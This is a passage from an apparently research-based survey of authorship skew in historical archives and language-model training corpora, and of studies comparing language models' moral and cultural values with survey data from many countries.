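Little is known for certain about who takes part. Törnberg found that Reddit's American users are more often male, better educated and more Democratic than the US population, but the users of one forum can differ a lot from those of the whole site. Commenters choose which posts to judge, and early or witty comments may attract more votes than careful ones.

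Yudkin and colleagues surveyed 510 Americans, chosen to match the census, to find out how much this matters. The results suggested that their findings apply beyond Reddit, at least to the kinds of dilemma Americans face. A similar survey in Ghana or Japan would be a harder test, since people there may disagree with the forum's users about what they owe a cousin who asks for money.

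## Audits of who wrote the archives and the training data

It is hard to find out who writes on a single Reddit forum, and harder to find out who produced the written record as a whole. For most of history only a minority of people could write, and heirs and archivists kept a fraction of what they wrote. Far more people write today, but engineers training language models collect some kinds of page more than others and often discard most of what they collect. Historians and computer scientists have measured parts of this process, mostly by counting or locating authors rather than studying what they believed.

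### Who could write, and whose papers survived

Historians often estimate literacy from signatures, because people who couldn't write their names made a mark instead. In *Literacy and the Social Order* (1980), David Cressy counted signatures and marks by witnesses in the church courts of the diocese of Norwich, in eastern England, between 1580 and 1700.

| Group | Share who made a mark |
|---|---|
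| Gentry | 2% |
| Yeomen (prosperous farmers) | 35% |
| Tradesmen and craftsmen | 44% |
| Husbandmen (small farmers) | 79% |
| Labourers | 85% |
| Women | 89% |

In the early 1840s, about a third of grooms and half of brides in England and Wales still signed the marriage register with a mark instead of their name.

Signatures are a rough measure of literacy. Schools taught reading before writing, so many people who made a mark instead of signing could read. But a labourer who could sign his name may never have written a letter, so even fewer ordinary people wrote about their lives than the table suggests. For example, much of the surviving advice on how servants should behave comes from people who employed them, so it is good evidence of what employers approved of but weak evidence of what servants thought their employers owed them.

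Literacy is only part of the problem. In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued that silences enter history at four points: when people create sources, assemble archives, select facts for a story, and later decide which stories matter. One of his cases is Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born colonel in the Haitian Revolution. Henry Christophe, a rival commander, had him killed. Christophe later became king and built a palace called Sans-Souci. Many writers took the name as an allusion to Frederick the Great's palace at Potsdam and hardly mentioned the colonel.

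On Trouillot's account, scanning every page in an archive would not remove its silences, because the scans would still reflect earlier decisions about what to write down and keep. Some computer scientists have suggested that people who build training corpora should learn from archivists. In reply, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, cite Trouillot and point out that archival institutions have themselves favoured the voices of colonisers over those of the colonised.

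Many historians are more hopeful, because courts questioned people who never wrote anything and clerks took down the answers. In *The gender division of labour in early modern England* (2020), Jane Whittle and Mark Hailwood collected 4,300 examples of work tasks from coroners' reports and court testimony in south-western England between 1500 and 1700. A witness might mention that she was milking when she saw a thief climb the wall. The court cared about the thief, so she had little reason to exaggerate or leave out the milking. Such asides are among the few written descriptions of ordinary conduct that nobody thought worth recording for its own sake.

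Court records cover people who happened to be near a dispute, and they do so in a clerk's wording. Natalie Zemon Davis showed in *Fiction in the Archives* (1987) how people in sixteenth-century France who wanted a royal pardon for a killing worked with a notary to fit their stories to what the king would forgive. These stories are better evidence of which excuses were accepted than of how the killings happened. Much of this material also remains in handwriting that few people can read. Engineers who train models only on old books mostly miss it and get the views of people who could publish.

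### Where web text comes from

Most audits of web text start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages dating back to 2008. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) report in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that versions of it supplied over 80% of the training text for GPT-3 and for Meta's first Llama model. They also found that English was the main language of 50.5% of the million most visited websites, followed by Japanese at 6.2% and Spanish at 6.0%, though only about a fifth of the world's people speak English. A 2025 sample of Common Crawl had a similar mix, but with more German and less pornography. The list of most visited sites undercounts Chinese sites because it comes from Google's Chrome browser, which few people in China use.

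A text's language is a poor guide to where it comes from, since people write English in Lagos and Delhi as well as in London. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to assign a country or territory to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public corpora built from Common Crawl.

They did this from the web address alone. First they sampled Common Crawl records from 2008 to 2026 and weighed clues to each site's country, such as a national ending like .de, a folder like /uk/, or the page's declared language code. From these they built a table giving a probable country for 1.3 million sites and parts of sites. They then looked up every document's address in the table and, if that failed, used a country code elsewhere in the address or the national ending. They ignored endings such as .tv and .ai, which companies all over the world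 buy.

The method assigned a country to 25.6% of the documents. Al Ghussin and colleagues checked samples of these labels against the server's country and the country the page declared. Even the labels they were most confident in matched the server's country only 22% of the time and the declared country 41%. Neither comparison can establish the correct country, since an Egyptian recipe site, for example, may use a French server. Still, the low agreement suggests that a web address is only loosely connected with any one place.

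Al Ghussin and colleagues conclude that the amount of text differs between regions by a factor of more than 100. For five regions, they report how much of the text is in English.

| Region | Documents in English | Documents in the region's other main languages |
|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 719.0 million | 0.3 million |
| Caribbean | 66.5 million | 3.6 million |
| Middle Africa | 20.5 million | 1.6 million |
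| Central America | 18.8 million | 33.9 million |
| Central Asia | 4.7 million | 15.7 million |

The British English label alone covers 1.33 billion documents, while these Central Asian languages have about 20 million. Central Asia has more people than Britain, so the corpora contain over 70 times as many documents per person for Britain. Errors in a few labels would not close a gap that large.

A regional label also doesn't mean that local people wrote the text. Most people in the Caribbean speak Spanish or Haitian Creole, yet nearly all the documents in its row are in English. Al Ghussin and colleagues examined 5,954 combinations of language and region and found that 34% drew more than half of their documents from a single site. In 83 cases, all the text came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translations. A model trained on such pages could become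 fluent in a language but learn almost nothing about how its speakers treat one another.

Outsiders also make many of the smaller datasets that researchers use to train and test language software. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 13,462 dataset records from research papers, noting where the makers worked and, if the paper gave enough evidence, whose language or behaviour the data represented. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to compare, foreign institutions had made most of the datasets about the country. Although these datasets are not pretraining corpora, a benchmark written by foreigners could reward a model for repeating foreigners' ideas about a place.

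### Wikipedia editors and Reddit users

Some websites, most importantly Wikipedia, have had more influence than their size suggests because engineers treated them as examples of good writing. Surveys by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, have generally put women at under a fifth of its editors. Gururangan and colleagues add that a small number of people produce most of the content, and that relatively few editors come from rural areas. Of the ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia, seven are US presidents and the only woman is Queen Victoria.

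Reddit users helped select the training data for GPT-2, a 2019 model, but didn't write most of it. OpenAI's engineers collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Gururangan and colleagues cite 2016 figures in which 71% of Reddit users were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% called themselves liberal, compared with 19% conservative.

OpenAI did not release this corpus, so Gururangan and colleagues examined a public replica. Three quarters of its documents came from about 3,100 of its 311,000 domains, and eight of the ten largest sources were British or American news organisations. Professional journalists therefore wrote much of the text, and an audience of mostly young men chose it. Racial minorities were underrepresented among journalists, making up 37% of the US population in 2018 but 17% of newsroom staff.

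Choosing pages by their upvotes also affects what the text is about. Widely shared links tend to provoke awe, anger or anxiety, so this method probably added reporting bias to the authorship skew.

### What older filters removed

A researcher can measure the effect of a quality filter more directly than the losses from an archive, by running the filter on a collection of text and seeing what it removes.

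When OpenAI's engineers drew more widely on Common Crawl for GPT-3 in 2020, they needed a way to pick out good pages. They trained a simple program to distinguish Wikipedia, books and the Reddit-linked pages from random web pages, then used its scores to choose which pages to keep. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Students wrote nearly all of the articles, so the study compared places rather than teenagers and professionals.

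The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from urban, wealthier and better-educated areas, though each difference was modest. In a statistical analysis of 968 schools, a school's average score rose by 1 percentage point with each doubling of local house prices, and by the same amount with each 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree. By these estimates, a school in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have a degree and a typical home costs $400,000 would score about 12 points higher than one in a wholly rural county where 15% have a degree and a typical home costs $100,000. But all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so local wealth was a weak predictor of a school's score.

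The subject of an article made a much bigger difference to its score. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food, and one about sport scored about 25 points higher. Articles with words such as "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower. This may matter more for a record of moral practice than the differences between schools. A student who described dinner with her grandparents would have been more likely to be filtered out than a classmate who wrote about the election, even if they lived on the same street. The filter therefore worsened an existing bias towards the newsworthy.

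Gururangan and colleagues found the same pattern in 12,100 exam essays by people learning English. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than essays about whether it is best to travel in a group, a question that tended to draw out personal experience. Examiners' grades correlated only weakly with the filter's scores (0.12). Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored about equally well, so the filter did not remove misinformation, a benefit that might have justified its other exclusions.

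In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) examined ten filters using 10.3 million websites. They chose sites with an "about" page, extracted the author's occupation and location from it where they could, and ran the filters on a different page from the same site. Six filters judged quality, and four judged whether a page was in English.

When Lucy and colleagues discarded the tenth of pages that scored lowest on the GPT-3 style filter, they lost 33% of the pages by home inspectors, which reduced the inspectors' share of the text by about a quarter. When they kept only the top tenth, they retained 38% of the pages by news correspondents, which nearly quadrupled the correspondents' share. The same slant in the scores therefore distorts a corpus much more when engineers discard most of the text.

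Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on five of the quality filters. Lucy and colleagues expected organisations, which can afford editors, to do better than individuals, but the filters generally kept individuals' pages more often. They also unexpectedly found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its GDP.

The filters also differed in whose pages they ranked highly. One based on Wikipedia put 20% of the pages by people who called themselves "momma" in its bottom tenth, twice the average. But one of the English-language filters put about 30% of the pages by people who called themselves "mummy", "Christian" or "missionary" in its top tenth. This is evidence against the common assumption that filtering always makes a corpus more secular and professional.

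The results for Asia were more consistent. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages included Chinese or another language beside the English, and some just contained many local names. For example, the filter could remove the page of a Taipei shopkeeper who kept the Chinese text when adding an English translation for visitors.

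### What newer filters keep

Engineers now often use a language model to judge the quality of text. To build FineWeb-Edu, a team at the AI company Hugging Face had a language model score half a million pieces of FineWeb text for their educational value, from 0 to 5. They then trained a smaller model to score hundreds of millions of other pieces, and kept those that scored at least 3. In samples that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored the same way, under 10% of the text passed.

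DataComp-LM, another open corpus from 2024, also kept about a tenth of its text. Its examples of good writing included popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", so Reddit's voters again helped choose training text.

These filters are as severe as the stricter setting in *AboutMe*, so any slant in their scores could have large effects. The direction is hard to guess. A complaint about a queue-jumper has little educational value and would probably fail, but a page explaining to new arrivals how people queue in Britain might pass. An educational filter could therefore increase the share of text that describes everyday norms while removing most of the text in which people argue about them. This is speculation, but an auditor could test it by scoring both kinds of page.

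### Websites that refuse to be copied

Since 2023, website owners have also changed the supply of text. A site's robots.txt file can list which crawlers (programs that copy web pages) may collect its content. Compliance is voluntary, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file. By September 2025, 10.6% of the top million sites and 25.2% of the top thousand had fully blocked GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI.

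News sites blocked it more often, and the rate depended heavily on the kind of news they published. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for political leaning and accuracy.

| Rating | Share that blocked GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual accuracy | 8.4% |
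| Low factual accuracy | 3.7% |

A similar pattern appeared among 15,200 sites that an earlier study had scored by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. About 7% of sites with a strongly partisan audience on either side blocked GPTBot, compared with 18.5% of sites with a mixed audience. In September 2022, before the wave of blocking, the two groups blocked Common Crawl's crawler at about the same rate.

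Over the same period, the share of FineWeb's text from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025, presumably counting only text from sites with a score. Elsewhere in the paper, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report much larger increases between the years before and after 2023, of 54.6% for left-wing sites and 43.5% for right-wing ones, and they do not reconcile the two sets of figures. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that the blocking caused the change, and partisan sites may have published more.

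The shift toward partisan sites could change the moral content of a corpus, because partisan writers on each side have their own concerns. In FineWeb, sentences from left-wing sites paired "human" with "rights" and "union" with "workers" unusually often, while sentences from right-wing sites did the same with "faith" and "God". A model's training data would then contain more moral argument that takes a side, and less text from outlets that try to report a dispute without taking one.

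Blocking may affect leading models less than the blocking rates imply. Engineers can still use copies that crawlers made earlier. Over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from domains that had since blocked Common Crawl's crawler from those pages. Some publishers have also signed deals with AI companies. The *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, for instance, allowed OpenAI's crawlers and blocked others. A company that can pay for news may have a more balanced corpus than academics who rely on public text.

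### Judging values by place and occupation

All of these audits use a proxy for values, such as an author's home town or job. These give some indication of what an author approves of, but neighbours and colleagues disagree about a great deal. Much of the missing text may also have no moral content. For example, if a filter removes a home inspector's page about damp, the corpus loses an author from a less prestigious trade but probably no moral opinion.

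A better audit would measure how much moral text each group contributes and what that text says. Al Ghussin and colleagues attempted something close to the first measurement by sorting text from each combination of language and region into 14 cultural topics, including norms and morals. But when two people sorted a sample by hand, they often disagreed, and the automatic labels matched their agreed answers only 22% of the time. The analysis could still show that English pages from India and the United States differed in their mix of topics by far more than chance would produce, but not reliably how much text about morality came from either country.

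The developers of the leading models do not publish their training corpora, so outsiders cannot run even these imperfect audits on the text that matters most. Lucy and colleagues note that prominent commercial models often lack the documentation needed to audit their filtering. FineWeb is a convenient substitute, but companies also train on licensed text and on text generated by their own models, either of which could widen or narrow the skew. Researchers therefore more often ask the finished models survey questions and compare the answers with those of real populations.

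## Surveys that compare models with populations

Researchers can put the World Values Survey's questions to a language model and measure how far its answers are from those of respondents in each country. This works even for commercial models whose training data is secret.

A survey can test a model's default values by asking whether divorce is ever justifiable, or its portrayed values by asking how people in Jordan would answer that question.

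### How to measure the distance

Suppose a survey asks people whether it is fine to let a friend join them near the front of a queue. A researcher asks a model to estimate the percentages for one country and gets the following result. The figures are invented.

| Answer | People in the country | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 10% | 30% |
| Agree | 20% | 40% |
| Disagree | 40% | 20% |
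| Strongly disagree | 30% | 10% |

The simplest measure is total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the two columns to match. In this case it is 0.4. It ignores the order of the options, so a move from "agree" to "disagree" counts the same as a move from one end of the scale to the other. For ordered answers, researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps each answer has to move:

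W = Σ |F_k − G_k| / (K − 1)

K is the number of options. F_k is the share of people whose answer is option k or an earlier one, G_k is the same share for the model, and the sum runs over every option except the last. The running totals in the table are 10%, 30% and 70% for people and 30%, 70% and 90% for the model. The differences add up to 0.8, and dividing by 3 gives a distance of about 0.27.

Some researchers ask the model to pick one option instead of estimating percentages. The distance then can't reach zero unless everyone in the country gives the same answer. In the example, the closest single answer is "disagree", which is still 0.23 away from the population. Asking the model many times and counting its replies doesn't solve the problem, because variation between those replies need not resemble disagreement between people.

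### The first comparisons

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a test called OpinionQA from about 1,500 Pew Research Center survey questions and compared models' answers with those of 60 groups in the United States. The models' default answers were about as far from the general public's as Democrats' answers on climate change are from Republicans'. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not close the gap. People over 65 were among the groups the models matched worst.

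Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which combines questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. The default answers of the model they tested were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the prompt named a country, the answers moved closer to opinion there. However, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) note in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* that the model's justifications could be stereotyped. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of its speakers.

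The best-known result from this period comes from *Which Humans?*, which Atari, Xue and colleagues first released in 2023. They put World Values Survey questions to OpenAI's GPT, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with answers from 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, then to those of a group including Canada, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. Its answers were furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

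Atari and colleagues then correlated GPT's answers with the average answers of people in each country. The similarity tended to be lower for countries more culturally distant from the United States (r = −.70 across 49 countries). If the relationship is roughly linear, cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation between countries in how well GPT matched them.

Similarity to GPT also rose with a country's level of development. The correlation was .85 with income per head, .85 with the UN's Human Development Index, and .69 with the share of people online. Authorship skew would produce a link with internet use, since people who are offline add little to the web. But rich countries also have more schools, archives and internet users, so these correlations don't establish which difference matters. GPT's answers were unlike those of any human population on two of the main dimensions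 along which countries' answers varied, so GPT did not simply match the average American.

These were default values, but Atari and colleagues also asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might complete a sentence beginning "I am". GPT mostly gave personal traits, such as athletic or hard-working. People in less WEIRD societies more often mention their family or social roles, so GPT's average person was rather like a Westerner.

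In 2024 Tao, Viberg and colleagues tested how much it helps to name a country in the prompt. They used the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two axes based on their residents' answers to ten World Values Survey questions. The first axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience to authority, to secular ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance and gender equality. EurekAlert!'s *ChatGPT cultural values map* shows the resulting map, with five versions of GPT among 107 countries and territories.

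When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were close to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When it asked for the answer of an average human being from a particular country, the answers of GPT-4 and its successors moved closer to those of the actual population for 71% to 81% of countries.

### Moral concern in 48 countries

The World Values Survey covers religion, politics, work and trust as well as right and wrong. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) focused on morality and on how models portray people's values. They asked GPT models how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity. They then compared the models' estimates with the answers of 90,802 people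 in those countries.

The models tended to overestimate overall moral concern in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and to underestimate it in non-Western countries, such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Across countries, they overestimated care in particular and underestimated purity. A summary for a psychology convention, *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, reports that the models stereotyped people from the Middle East the most.

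*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), a report for the news site PsyPost, lists the models as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, along with versions of Meta's LLaMa and Google's Gemini Pro. All are several generations old. It also reports that the psychologists repeated the test in local languages with 4,666 new participants from nine countries, and tried another questionnaire, based on a different theory of morality, with data from 63 countries. The pattern was similar both times, so it doesn't depend on English or on one list of moral concerns.

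The models may underestimate moral concern in Nigeria because they give countries similar scores, rather than because they reproduce a negative stereotype of Nigerians. If people in Nigeria report stronger moral concern than people in Canada, a model that gave both countries a middling score would underestimate Nigeria and overestimate Canada. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reported this kind of compression, in which models make countries' moral views look more alike than they are. Under either explanation, anyone who relied on the model would think Nigerians less morally concerned than they say they are.

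The questionnaire itself could account for some of the error. People in some cultures are more likely to agree with statements or choose the ends of a scale, and a model may not reproduce that habit even if it predicts their values accurately. According to the review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, researchers have had trouble showing that the older moral foundations questionnaire measures the same things outside the West. The newer version, which separates equality from proportionality as Zewail and her co-authors did, performed better in a study of 19 countries. Zewail and her co-authors also drew their main sample from online volunteers, who are probably better educated and more connected than their neighbours. This sample alone can't show how far the models were from the views of, say, Moroccans who are rarely online.

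### Right place, wrong year

Newer models do much better in one respect. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four recent models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on the map that Tao and colleagues had used. They chose 40 countries that the World Values Survey had covered at least three times between about 1999 and 2023. The models estimated the percentage of people who would give each answer, and the researchers averaged ten estimates for each question.

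The table shows the models' average distance from countries' latest survey positions and two measures of how well the models tracked change. The last column gives the typical share of real movement that a model reproduced in ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction.

| Model | Distance, no country named | Distance, country named | Years behind the latest survey | Share of change captured |
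|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 6.0 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 4.5 | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 4.7 | 68% |

When Daryani and colleagues asked only about "a population of adults", the models did worse than if they had placed every country at the centre of the map, which would have given an average error of 0.40. Naming a country in the prompt reduced the models' error by roughly 60% or more. A model can therefore place people in general far from the centre even when it places Jordanians or Brazilians fairly accurately.

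Some slant remained after the researchers named a country. Claude, GPT and Qwen placed countries too far towards self-expression, but Gemini did not. Claude, Gemini and GPT also made countries look slightly too traditional, while Qwen made them look too secular. Therefore, not every model makes people everywhere look like secular Westerners.

The models made some of their largest errors on countries that produce a lot of text, which counts against the idea that models are least accurate about people who write least. They placed Iran most accurately, with an average error of 0.09, and Thailand least accurately, at 0.40. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the worst five. Japanese is one of the leading languages on the web, and Daryani and colleagues note that most of these countries have plenty of text online. The quantity of text may matter less than whether people write about the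 values in question, or how directly they state them.

This also fits poorly with Zewail and colleagues' finding that errors were largest in the Middle East. Newer models may have improved, but the two tests also measure different things. The map gives a lot of weight to religion, so a model that knows most Iranians tell pollsters God is important to them can place Iran well even if it misjudges how strongly they value fairness or loyalty.

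Models' training text may also include the survey's results. The Inglehart–Welzel map is famous, and books, articles and web pages describe where countries fall on it. Accurate placement could therefore come partly from these descriptions rather than from inferences based on how Iranians or Brazilians write about their lives. Daryani and colleagues' design can't separate the two sources.

To measure how out of date the models were, the researchers asked them about a country without giving a year and checked which of that country's surveys best matched the answer. For Claude, the latest survey was the best match in only 36% of the 36 countries whose survey answers had changed noticeably. For Gemini and Qwen, the figure was about 57%. This measure exaggerates the lag somewhat, because the best match can be earlier than the latest survey but never later, so even random errors make a model look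 out of date. But many of the latest surveys date from 2017 or 2018, so a model that lags behind them is even further behind the present.

A pretraining corpus could produce a lag like this because it contains pages from many years, and a page about family life in Thailand in 2010 remains after Thai attitudes change. But naming the year of the latest survey changed the average distance by less than 0.01 for every model, and it should have helped more if old text were the whole problem.

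The models usually moved countries in roughly the right direction, but not far enough. They moved the four countries that had barely changed (Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus) more than the surveys showed. Most societies in the sample became more secular and more focused on self-expression, so a model could usually get the direction right just by predicting that change for every country.

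Daryani and colleagues tested this by shuffling the order of each model's movements between periods. If a model's output reflected when a country had changed, its movements should match the surveys better in their true order than when shuffled. Gemini's did in every version of the test. The results for Claude and GPT depended on which countries the researchers included, and the order made no difference for Qwen.

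Six countries in the sample reversed direction: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. They are a harder test because a general assumption that countries modernise over time gives the wrong answer. With four models, there were 24 chances to reproduce a reversal. The models' answers turned sharply at the right time in seven cases, but moved at least half as far as the country had in only four of those. Claude's answers for Zimbabwe, for example, reversed at the right survey but moved only 19% as far as the country had.

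These failures matter for anyone who uses text as a record of moral practice over time. A model asked about Indonesian values in 2001 and 2018 will probably give answers that fit a steady trend, even if Indonesians changed their minds in between. Still, the model may have learned more history than a survey prompt brings out. Daryani and colleagues caution that a failure to answer doesn't prove the information is absent.

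### Changing the language or naming the country

In July 2026, Wedgwood and colleagues tested whether writing to a model in a language such as Arabic brings its answers closer to the values of that language's speakers. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, covering seven languages and 13 countries. They first recorded each model's answer in English with no country named, then measured whether four changes to the prompt brought the answer closer to the survey results. Positive numbers in the table mean the answer moved closer.

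| Change to the prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | +0.012 | −0.034 |
| User says which country they are from | +0.007 | +0.018 | +0.038 | −0.007 |
| Model answers as if from the country | +0.031 | +0.019 | +0.059 | +0.020 |
| Model predicts how someone there would answer | +0.073 | +0.019 | +0.075 | +0.034 |

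Changing only the language of the prompt made three of the four models slightly worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it was no better than role play. So a model can contain information about a country that doesn't show in its default answers, even when a user from that country writes in their own language.

Wedgwood and colleagues had asked for single answers, so the distance could not fall to zero on any question that divided people. The original distances were between about 0.31 and 0.37, and the gains look small beside them. GPT-5.4's improvement from 0.343 to 0.270 is a larger share of the possible reduction than of its original distance.

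Naming the country improved predictions most on religion, and in countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India. It hardly helped GPT in Britain, Canada and the United States, and it made Qwen's predictions worse in all three. When a country's values were already close to the default answer, naming it often led the models to change their answers to the wrong questions. The models also predicted trust in institutions poorly. GPT exaggerated how far trust in India was above the world average, and missed the unusually high trust that people in China report. Outsiders may write about Chinese institutions quite differently from how Chinese respondents describe them to an interviewer, though respondents may also be cautious in their answers.

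Wedgwood and colleagues found little sign that a model built for one region does better there. Jais, an Arabic model, got slightly worse on the three Arab countries when asked to predict, while all four general models improved. Airavata, a Hindi model, matched Claude on India but was well behind GPT and Gemini. These regional models are much smaller, so the comparison shows only that local text in a small model is no substitute for general ability, not that local text is useless.

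Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, looked more closely at language and default values. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to rate how justifiable various acts were on a scale from 1 to 10. They used the interview languages of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, and didn't tell the model which country they had in mind.

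The answers varied between languages, but the variation didn't follow national opinion. The answers matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The differences between WEIRD countries and the rest shrank, while countries within each group mostly stayed as far apart as before or moved slightly further apart.

The results also depended on the subject. On tax cheating, fare-dodging and bribery, the model condemned almost everything in every language, and more strongly than people did. On homosexuality, abortion and divorce, its answers clustered around those typical of WEIRD countries. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's did. Vicario and colleagues interpret the direction of some errors inconsistently. They take a negative difference to mean that the model is stricter than the population on abortion and similar issues,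 but more lenient on the death penalty, suicide and prostitution. The compression is better supported than any claim about whether the model is stricter or more lenient than people outside the West.

### Whether the wording decides the answer

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to alter models' moral judgements. An answer that changes with the labels is a poor guide to a model's values. The way earlier researchers had presented the options had also biased their results, and Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements are untenable.

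Daryani and colleagues asked models to estimate percentages instead of choosing a single answer. They say this approach seems fairly robust to changes in wording, and cite work on World Values Survey questions in which estimates from the original and altered prompts correlated above 0.96. This evidence supports their method well, though a correlation would not reveal a change that raised every estimate by the same amount. It gives less support to older studies in which a model had to choose one option.

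It also covers only small changes in wording. Wedgwood and colleagues got different results for the same country depending on whether they asked for role play or a prediction, which are different questions. A researcher who reports that a model "matches Egypt" should therefore say which question produced the match. Refusals can also distort the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions, and it refused especially often in Arabic. Its score covers only the questions it answered, which may not include the most sensitive ones.

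### The company's part in a Western default

Atari and colleagues think that WEIRD training text is the most likely cause of GPT's slant, but they acknowledge that post-training, in which companies teach their assistants to avoid harmful or offensive answers, could also cause it. Societies disagree about what is offensive. If most of the people who rate a model's answers share an American view of good manners, their ratings could produce a Western default even if the corpus were balanced.

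Early evidence suggests that the text is also slanted. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) describes a drift in cultural values in early GPT-3. OpenAI's first release of GPT-3, in 2020, was a base model, so any slant in it has to come from the choice and content of its training text.

The label "Western" also combines geographic origin with secular, liberal views, and the two may have different causes. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models' answers were closest to those of Americans with lower incomes, moderate politics and Christian beliefs, while models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and well-paid Americans. *AI Psychometrics* gave several language models the older moral foundations questionnaire and found that they put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate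 Americans did, which also doesn't fit the description of models as liberal. Web text may have made the early models American, and post-training may have made the later ones more liberal, but this is a guess because the studies used different models and questions.

Post-training could also affect the values a model portrays. A company that discourages stereotypes may make its model reluctant to say that people in one country are much less tolerant than people in another, and this would look like compression. Vicario and colleagues' finding on bribery and fare-dodging is also hard to interpret, because written complaints nearly always condemn such acts and a cautious company would train its model to condemn them too. A survey of the finished model can't separate these causes. That requires experiments on the same model before and after post-training.

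### What people tell interviewers

These studies all compare models with what people say. Most participants in the World Values Survey answer an interviewer face to face, often at home, and some will give the answer that sounds respectable. A model that matches their answers therefore matches the values they profess. They may not live by those values, as may have been true of the drivers in the hospital garage who dropped their handbills on the floor.

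Defenders of the survey can point to evidence, cited by Atari and colleagues, that a country's answers strongly predict how its people treat others, how corrupt it is, and the size of its untaxed economy. If so, the answers reflect more than politeness, and a model that places countries correctly has probably learned something about how they differ in conduct.

But that evidence concerns differences between countries and doesn't show how common any behaviour is. If Danes and Italians both rated fare-dodging at about 2 out of 10, a model could predict both ratings exactly and still fail to predict whether one passenger in 100 or one in ten travels without a ticket.

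## Experiments on predicting what people do

Researchers can test more directly whether a language model has learned how people behave, and not only what they approve of, by having it predict what someone will do and comparing the prediction with what that person did.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, ran this test on 10,050 decisions people made in strategic games, using 120 pairs of models. Each pair had a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer, so a consistent difference within the pairs is more likely to come from post-training than from the pretraining corpus.

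### Predicting moves in repeated games

The games had several rounds, so players could react to how the other side had treated them. There were four kinds:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which loses value each round. If they fail to agree in time, neither gets anything.
- In persuasion, a seller describes a product to a buyer in each of 20 rounds. The seller profits from every sale, whether or not the product is good, so the buyer has to judge from experience whether to believe the description.
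- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and either can walk away and trade with somebody else.
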